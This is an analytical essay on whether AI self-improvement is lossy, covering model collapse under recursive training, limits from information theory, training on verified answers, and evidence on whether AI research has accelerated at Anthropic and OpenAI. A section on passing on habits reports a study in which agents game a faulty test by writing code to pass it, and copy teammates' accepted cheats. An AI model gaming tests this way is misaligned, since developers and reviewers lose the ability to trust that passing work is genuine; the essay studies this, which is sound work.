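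The developer should also give each copy Epoch AI's task, with the same computing budget and several human inventions that none of the copies had seen. If the copies with more training came steadily closer to the human results, and the experts' grades for other work kept rising too, faster progress on checkable tasks would be improving AI generally. If the grades levelled off but the copies' inventions kept getting better, AI research could accelerate while most other abilities improved only as real-world data became available. If both levelled off while maths and coding scores kept rising, Lambert's objection would hold for the feedback loop itself.

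## Whether information is lost from one model generation to the next

Lambert uses "lossy" to mean friction in the work of improving AI. Taken literally, the word could also mean that each generation of models passes on less information than it received. This could happen because models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. If every generation lost a little information, self-improvement could gradually stall no matter how much research AI did.

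### Refitting a bell curve

Suppose the heights of adults in a country follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A simple model of heights needs only two numbers, a mean and a variance (the square of the standard deviation). We train the model by measuring 100 people and using the mean and variance of their heights. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, the curve that makes those heights most probable. We then discard the measurements, draw 100 made-up heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to them, and repeat.

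On average, the heights in a sample lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance tends to come out too small. With n samples a round and a true variance of σ²:

expected variance after t rounds = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

When n is 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation is about 6 cm. The middle of the curve still looks reasonable, but the extremes have almost gone. If the mean is still 170 cm, the share of people taller than 190 cm has fallen from about one in 44 to about one in 2,100.

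Statisticians often correct for the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. This keeps the expected variance constant, but a typical run still loses its variance. For example, if each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average multiplier is 1, but one round of each leaves only 75% of the variance. After many rounds, almost every run has a tiny variance, and a few runs with enormous variance keep the average up.

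Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved that the corrected estimates behave this way. If the sample size is fixed and every model trains only on its predecessor's output, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. They call the general phenomenon model collapse. Rare kinds of data disappear first. A kind of document that makes up one in 2,000 has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and once it is absent, later models cannot recover it. Models can also lose information because they are too simple for the data or because training does not find the best fit.

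Shumailov and colleagues then tested a language model with 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models got worse at predicting real text and began to produce sentences the first model would never have written. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

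Collapse can also be very slow. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that, in a simple model with a fixed list of possible outputs, the expected number of rounds before only one output remains grows in proportion to the number of samples. They conclude that, taken at face value, this model implies virtually no present threat. The bell curve also narrows slowly, losing about 0.001% of its expected variance over ten rounds of a million samples each. Rare items would disappear much sooner, though, and they may be what a researcher most needs.

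### Keeping the original data

Developers normally keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on children's stories to compare keeping old data with discarding it. When each generation's synthetic stories replaced the previous ones, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger dataset's size alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large set of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

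Their result for images was less reassuring. With accumulated data, a model that generated faces still got worse, though much more slowly, and it lost details such as glasses.

They also proved that in linear models, which fit straight-line relationships, the error grows steadily with every round if synthetic data replace the old data. If the synthetic data are added to the old data instead, the error stays below a fixed limit, because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. The extra errors shrink like the terms of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, whose total never exceeds about 1.64.

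Keeping the data helps just as much with the bell curve. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proved that if the original n samples stay in the pool, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times its true value. With 100 real heights, the expected variance stays at 98% or more of the true value, even if everything added afterwards is synthetic.

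These guarantees have limits. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) constructs families of distributions for which the first model is accurate but the second can collapse immediately, even when the original data are kept. The examples are artificial, but they show that keeping the data is not enough for every kind of model. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that even 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. This harm differs from collapse, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

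Avoiding decline isn't enough for self-improvement either. In the bell curve example, a developer who adds only synthetic heights never learns more about the country than they did from the first 100 people.

### When fresh data run out

The strongest claim that self-improvement must degenerate comes from Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. He considers a loop in which each model learns from a mixture:

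training data = α × (fresh data from the world) + (1 − α) × (the current model's output)

The proof assumes that each round fits the model to a finite sample of this mixture by maximum likelihood, or an equivalent measure of error, and that the share of fresh data, α, goes to zero. Zenil argues that a singularity would require the last condition, because a truly autonomous system must eventually rely on its own output. Under these conditions, the models lose variety and drift from reality. Combining several models only delays this, because they reinforce the errors they share.

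Fresh data pull the model back towards the truth. If sampling noise moves the fitted mean by about a tenth of a standard deviation each round, the typical error levels off at about 0.23 standard deviations with 10% fresh data and 0.71 with 1%. With no fresh data, the error keeps growing and typically reaches a full standard deviation after 100 rounds.

However, Zenil's loop trains only on fresh data and the latest model's output, without an archive of everything collected before. Turgeman and Tirer studied a loop with an archive, in which training treats real and synthetic samples alike. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if this sum is infinite:

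Σ (fresh share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the archive)

Any constant share of fresh data is enough for convergence, and the share can even shrink to zero if it does so slowly. With batches of equal size, convergence fails if the fresh share in round t is 1/√t but succeeds if it is roughly 1/ln t. In round 10,000, these shares are 1% and about 11%. When convergence fails, the error settles at some positive level instead of growing without limit. So if developers keep an archive, Zenil's conclusion does not follow just from fresh data disappearing.

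Convergence can still be too slow to be useful. With only real data, halving the squared error takes twice as much data. If 90% of every new batch is synthetic, it takes 32 times as much data, and if 99% is synthetic, about a million billion times as much. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that identifying synthetic data is worth the effort when it makes up more than half of what a developer collects.

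Their proof also concerns a model that can represent the truth exactly, since it fits normal curves to normally distributed data. Image generators can't do this with real images. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in a common type of image generator, and one of them alone is enough to pull successive models away from real images, even when every round includes some fresh images.

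### What computing can add

A more general argument against self-improvement uses the data processing inequality. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the data a developer has, and Z anything a computer produces from that data alone. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a polling company interviews 1,000 voters and asks a model to write a million more answers based on theirs. The million answers contain no new evidence about how everyone else will vote. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, notes that the inequality holds only "in the absence of additional information sources". If the company interviews one more voter, the inequality no longer applies.

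The inequality also ignores how much computing it takes to extract information. The number 8,051 completely determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so in the inequality's sense anyone who has the number already has the factors. In practice someone has to work them out, which can take an enormous amount of computing for very large numbers.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the classical theory misleading for AI. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules and the learning method are short, so by the usual measures the trained program contains almost no information beyond them. The paper proposes a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Computation can increase epiplexity,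 but high epiplexity does not guarantee that what the learner extracts will be useful for a particular task.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a more recent example. The result followed from axioms mathematicians already had, but nobody knew that it did. A model trained on the proof would learn something earlier models had not learned.

AI research benefits from this more than most sciences do. A training run is a computation, so the result of trying a new method is already implicit in the code and the data. A company needs chips to find out the result, but no new observations of the outside world. The training run doesn't determine whether customers will find the resulting model useful.

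### Training on checked answers

Errors can build up quickly when a model learns from its own answers and nothing checks them. If each round makes 1% of the remaining correct answers wrong, about 61% are still correct after 50 rounds. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes this "error avalanching" in models trained on their own answers to add longer and longer numbers, and cites reliable verifiers as one way to reduce the risk.

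Zenil compared loops with and without outside evidence in a small experiment. A program was given the first eight digits of a binary sequence and had to infer the hidden rule. Over 14 rounds, one version added its own predictions to the evidence, and its accuracy on later digits stayed at about 54%, barely better than guessing. A second version received one true digit per round, from a random position, and reached 99%. A third received the digit its predictions were least certain about and reached 100%. All three always fit the evidence they had accepted perfectly, so the first version's fit to its own evidence did not show whether its predictions were right.

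That experiment supplied correct answers, whereas a program test or proof checker usually shows only whether an answer passes. The less predictable this result is, the more information it carries. Each result carries one bit if the model passes the task half the time, but only about 0.08 bits on average if it passes 1% or 99% of the time. If the model never passes, it has no successful attempts to learn from.

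Gains from a fixed set of tasks should therefore level off as the model masters those within reach, even with a perfect checker. Further gains require harder tasks, some of which models can supply themselves. Liu and colleagues describe Absolute Zero, in which a model invents reasoning tasks and checks them by running code, and R-Zero, which alternates between training a challenger to set problems and a solver to answer them. But a model that chooses its own training data is limited by its current abilities, as *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so it may not find the tasks that would teach it most.

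Evidence on where the gains level off is limited. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-improvement "consistently saturates", but much of its support comes from models that repeatedly revise an answer without outside feedback, a much weaker method than training on checked answers. According to the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift*, the 2026 workshop paper *SAHOO* found most of the useful gains in the first few cycles of self-improvement. After about five to eight cycles, further gains came with growing losses in alignment. Factual accuracy was harder to preserve than coding skill, which fits the idea that models lose most where checking is weakest. But a handful of cycles in one study cannot show where the limit is for frontier models, whose developers keep adding tasks.

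### Passing on errors and habits

A model can also pass on traits its developers never wanted. If it states a falsehood and the next model trains on that text, the next model may learn the falsehood. A model can lose variety and inherit errors at the same time. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* that repeated training on model-written instructions can strengthen skills a model already has and weaken the ones it lacks. An average score could hide the losses for some time. They got steadier improvement by generating new examples from the model's failures and selecting those near the edge of its knowledge.

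Reward hacking can spread between agents even without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

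When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Agents in teams could see a record of their teammates' work. When that record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The size of the effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

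The evidence that the habit lasts is weaker. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so the experiments show how cheating spreads within one generation, not from one to the next.

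Cheating would pass to the next generation through the training data. A developer who kept only the code that passed these tests would discard every honest solution and keep the cheats. Vaid cites earlier studies in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in unrelated tasks, but leaves open whether training on cheats that passed the tests would do lasting damage. The risk is greatest when a checker is good enough for a company to trust but still has mistakes that models can find.

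### Where the literal claim holds

The claim that information is lost between generations, taken literally, fits pretraining poorly. Developers can train each new model on the original human text, so it isn't limited to what its predecessor retained. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that the training text for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three generations. Synthetic text on the web may make each new batch of data less informative, but the older text is still available.

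Training a model on its predecessor's answers loses information, because the new model learns only what the old one happened to write, but the loss need not accumulate over generations. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model draws only on stable sources. Problems arise when a long chain of models has no stable source.

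The claim barely applies to reinforcement learning with proof checkers or program tests. Zenil explicitly exempts this case because the truth is then "encoded in a formal, executable environment". He is right that no perfect checker exists for open-ended work, but an imperfect checker can still add information. It must be right more often than the model's own judgement, and the model must not be able to learn to exploit its errors.

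The claim that information is lost between generations is strongest when models write the examples, other models judge them, and those judges learned from earlier models' verdicts. Much open-ended post-training could move toward this setup as companies replace human ratings with cheaper ones from AI. Regular human judgements, experimental results or user reports would keep the training tied to evidence from outside the models. Even without such evidence, the feedback loop between AI and AI research would stop accelerating only if the share of information lost grew fast enough as models improved.

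## Whether AI progress has accelerated

Everyone in this argument expects AI to speed up AI research to some extent. They disagree about whether each speed-up will help cause another. Until late 2026, outsiders had little data on the pace of progress inside the leading companies. Then Anthropic let METR study its internal records, and OpenAI published some of its own. These records make it possible to check whether the pace has risen, but the more important question of whether it is still rising is harder to answer.

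### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

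The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who replotted METR's data puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimated a slope at which a gain of 15 points corresponds to about ten times as much training compute, and a gain of 29 points to about 85 times as much.

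The interval reflects only the scatter of the scores around the trend. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would hide some of Anthropic's progress in the comparison.

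METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025.

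AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic withheld

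Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, other key measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

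Seeing the evidence might not settle the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

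Salvaggio criticises both the redactions and Anthropic's commercial interest in the result. A company preparing to sell shares benefits if investors believe its AI speeds up its research. Tom's Hardware made a similar point about the productivity figures Anthropic released in June, which nobody had audited and which came out days after the company filed to go public.

But Anthropic has sometimes played the acceleration down. In its public risk report in August, it said that progress had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

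The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Under the policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra compute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, read METR's review as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

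Anthropic had reasons to want both a high number and a low one, so its interest in selling shares does not explain the result by itself. The redactions are a bigger problem, because the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends on METR's judgement of evidence that nobody else can check.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra's estimate that AI has made researchers about ten times as productive is based on METR's finding that the overall rate of progress had doubled. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so better methods had to provide all the extra progress. Suppose methods and compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to provide two thirds of the progress, they have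 to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the increase in labour needed is the square of the speed-up in methods. Her range for that speed-up, two to three times, would therefore require four to nine times as much labour.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's reasoning to other values of that estimate, assuming that methods previously accounted for half of all progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

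| Overall progress compared with the old pace | Progress in methods | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The amount of extra labour needed also depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. If other factors caused a fifth of it, methods would have improved about 1.4 times as fast as before without AI's help. AI then only had to double that rate, which takes about four times the labour.

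Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose efficiency would normally triple in a year but has grown twice as fast for six months, so that it is now 1.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If research gets harder in proportion to efficiency, keeping up the faster pace takes 1.7 times as much research effort, and therefore three times as much labour. A fourfold speed-up would have to become twelvefold to sustain that pace. Cotra settles on a speed-up of about tenfold.

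Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which Anthropic's researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people have to coordinate and so usually get less than ten times as much done as one.

She then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Better models would further speed up researchers, who would then produce the next models sooner. Her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

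Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles each time models gain as much capability as they used to gain in a year. After the first doubling, the next gain of that size takes six months, the one after it takes three months, and the one after that takes six weeks. If this continued, infinitely many such gains would fit into the 12 months after the first doubling.

The extrapolation requires much more than a doubling that has already happened. Under the table's assumptions, progress at four times the old pace takes 49 times the labour, and progress at eight times the old pace takes 225 times, even before easy ideas run out. Work that still moves at human speed can make up no more than about 2% of the original work for a 49-fold speed-up, and 0.4% for a 225-fold one. AI would therefore have to take over nearly all of AI research within months, including the parts that require judgement it still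 lacks.

The extrapolation also requires new models every few weeks, but a frontier training run can take three months. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while superintelligence would require similar gains in everything else. The extrapolation shows how little time there would be if the feedback were strong enough, but METR's result does not show that it is.

### How much faster researchers think they work

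If ideas had not become harder to find, then on Cotra's assumptions the fourfold gain Anthropic staff reported in the spring would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and the 12-fold gain they report now would make it 2.2 times as fast. The answers are therefore roughly consistent with the benchmark trend.

However, people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that they took 20% longer with it. A follow-up with newer tools produced unreliable data because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal suggests that the tools had become more useful, or at least more pleasant to use, but it doesn't show by how much.

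In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic survey that the company had used as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Estimates also depend on what people think they are estimating. In a wider survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the fourfold claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but staff who did four hours' work in every hour, meetings included. According to the post, a gain that large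 is very unlikely for the models of the time.

Kwa (2026) tried to avoid opinions by starting from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge, which had risen eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

gain in research output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer hardly changes with how well coding substitutes for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, AI must have made coding much more than eight times as fast to produce that much code, which frees up time for other work. If it substitutes well, researchers must have shifted more of their time into coding, so AI raised the output of each hour of coding by less than the total suggests.

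The weak point is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they used AI. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about two times. Researchers may also write programs they would never have bothered with before, which add little to their research. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

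Kwa made his estimate in July, so it does not contradict a larger gain in October. Code per person rose to 2.5 times its old level by the end of 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times by mid-2026. This is good evidence that AI's help was growing quickly, even if every number is too high.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, nine months of the new trend lowered the loss by more than the previous three years had.

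This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, and it also falls over time. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

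The old trend was also unusually flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time, but mostly through post-training and the move to reasoning models. After such a slow period for pretraining, a return to normal progress would look like a dramatic acceleration.

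OpenAI's recent progress may have come from working through a backlog of research. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then apply that research, and the chips it had acquired in the meantime, in a few quick steps. Human researchers could have done most of this without much help from AI. The gains would also be hard to repeat, because OpenAI can work through a two-year backlog only once.

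The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect the scores unless it corrected for the change.

Broader measures do not show the same break, which is the larger puzzle. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts each token, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If so, a model with much better pretraining could have only a modest advantage on benchmarks if it uses a long chain of reasoning less effectively.

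The loss record shows that pretraining at OpenAI has improved much faster since February, but it does not yet show why. The speedup is weak evidence of a feedback loop until it also appears in the models' capabilities or in how quickly OpenAI's research produces further gains.

### Discoveries in public

If AI is speeding up research in general, discoveries should be arriving faster outside AI companies too. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for such a speedup in August, using public records from many fields.

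The clearest change was in computer security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Growth was smaller for the vulnerabilities that matter most, which are the severe ones and those that attackers used.

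Mathematics had probably sped up too, though METR found this harder to measure. Monthly preprints in combinatorics almost doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists. Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the August evidence understates AI's effect on mathematics.

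For algorithms, by contrast, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running efforts to make software better or faster. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Progress on the theoretical limit for multiplying large matrices had slowed almost to nothing. AI had set or contributed to some records in the competitions to train small networks quickly, but even there the trend did not change the way it had for vulnerabilities.

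METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because algorithms are easy to score and AI companies have reported using their models to improve their own algorithms. Better algorithms matter more to the feedback loop than finding vulnerabilities or proving theorems. If AI could easily find large improvements in any program that can be scored, public algorithm records should have started to fall faster.

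There are several possible reasons why public algorithms such as Stockfish had not improved faster by August. People have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on making Stockfish stronger. Some of these algorithms may have little room left to improve. Companies have good reason to keep improvements in AI training secret, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much its public models help with frontier AI development. The public record is therefore reasonable evidence that AI had not sped up all algorithmic research by August, but poor evidence about the work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

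### Reasoning models, Mythos and the frontier

Anthropic's acceleration may have a less dramatic explanation. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) written after METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the ECI scores of the best available models began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's models alone produced that change. Anthropic's trend also became about twice as steep, but not until late 2025.

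On this account, each company sped up once. Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning that OpenAI had a year earlier. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and also attributed it to reasoning models.

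This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. OpenAI's earlier acceleration had already raised the industry's trend, so Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller by comparison.

Combined revenue can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose.

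Claude Mythos Preview scored well above Anthropic's previous trend in April. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this may be because the model was larger and used more training compute than usual. If so, later models would fall back towards the old pace. The post also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more to its own internal benchmarks than to independent ones, which would inflate its scores.

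Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change, would be a defensible reading of the data from public models alone. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which kept rising steeply after Mythos. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. In the replotted data, a jump at Mythos fits well if the trend afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump might therefore account for part of the acceleration, but it does not fit the data on its own.

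METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which also counts against the idea that Mythos was just bigger. This does not rule out other explanations, such as the late arrival of reasoning models or more hiring. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, two named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. METR still attributed most of the current pace to AI. That is the best-informed judgement available, but METR's reasons for it are among the material Anthropic removed.

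### Who expected a doubling

Several well-informed forecasters expected less acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. Progress meant growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with better methods. Experts put the chance at 20%, and forecasters with strong records at predicting other events put it at 8%. A doubling at one company does not meet that standard, but it makes both estimates look low.

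Mowshowitz says current progress is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. He also quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it by the end of that year. Lambert forecast rapid progress without giving a rate, and his phrase "more linear than exponential" can describe a steeper straight line on the ECI as well as the old one. METR's result is therefore stronger evidence against people who expected AI to make little difference than against Lambert.

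### One speed-up or the first of many

Naam thinks the loop is several times too weak to sustain itself and sees no sign of a runaway so far. A doubled pace is consistent with that view, because a loop strength of 0.5 is enough to produce it while staff and chips keep growing as before. A final pace of 1.4, METR's lower figure, would imply a strength of 0.29, and even a pace of 2.9 would imply only 0.66.

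Lossy self-improvement predicts that automating much of the engineering would speed up research once, after which progress could continue at the faster pace for years without becoming an explosion.

But a runaway loop would also double the pace before increasing it further. Suppose the feedback arrives in rounds. At a loop strength of 0.5, the pace goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and each increase is half the previous one. At a strength of 1.2, it goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and the increases keep growing. Knowing only that the pace is now about 2 is therefore not enough to tell which loop produced it.

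METR's main estimate does not distinguish them either, because it compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after. The reader who replotted the data suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. Anthropic's statements loosely fit this. In April it described the acceleration as well short of a doubling, and by November it was telling investors that a doubling might be imminent. But these statements rest on different measures, and a loop strength of 0.5 would also produce a rising pace at first.

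Faster hiring and extra chips can also speed up progress, making the effect of AI improving AI look stronger than it is. If progress kept accelerating for several generations of models while the number of researchers and the amount of hardware stayed the same, better AI would be the only plausible cause. Friction might still waste much of the effort, but it would not be growing fast enough to prevent the acceleration, and the central claim of lossy self-improvement would be wrong.

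No frontier company is likely to stop hiring and adding hardware to find out. The closest substitute is to track the AECI alongside staff numbers and all research compute, for both experiments and AI researchers. If those inputs grow at their old rates and the index gains another 29 points or so by October 2027, the doubling will look like a one-time increase. A gain closer to 60 points would mean the pace had doubled again.
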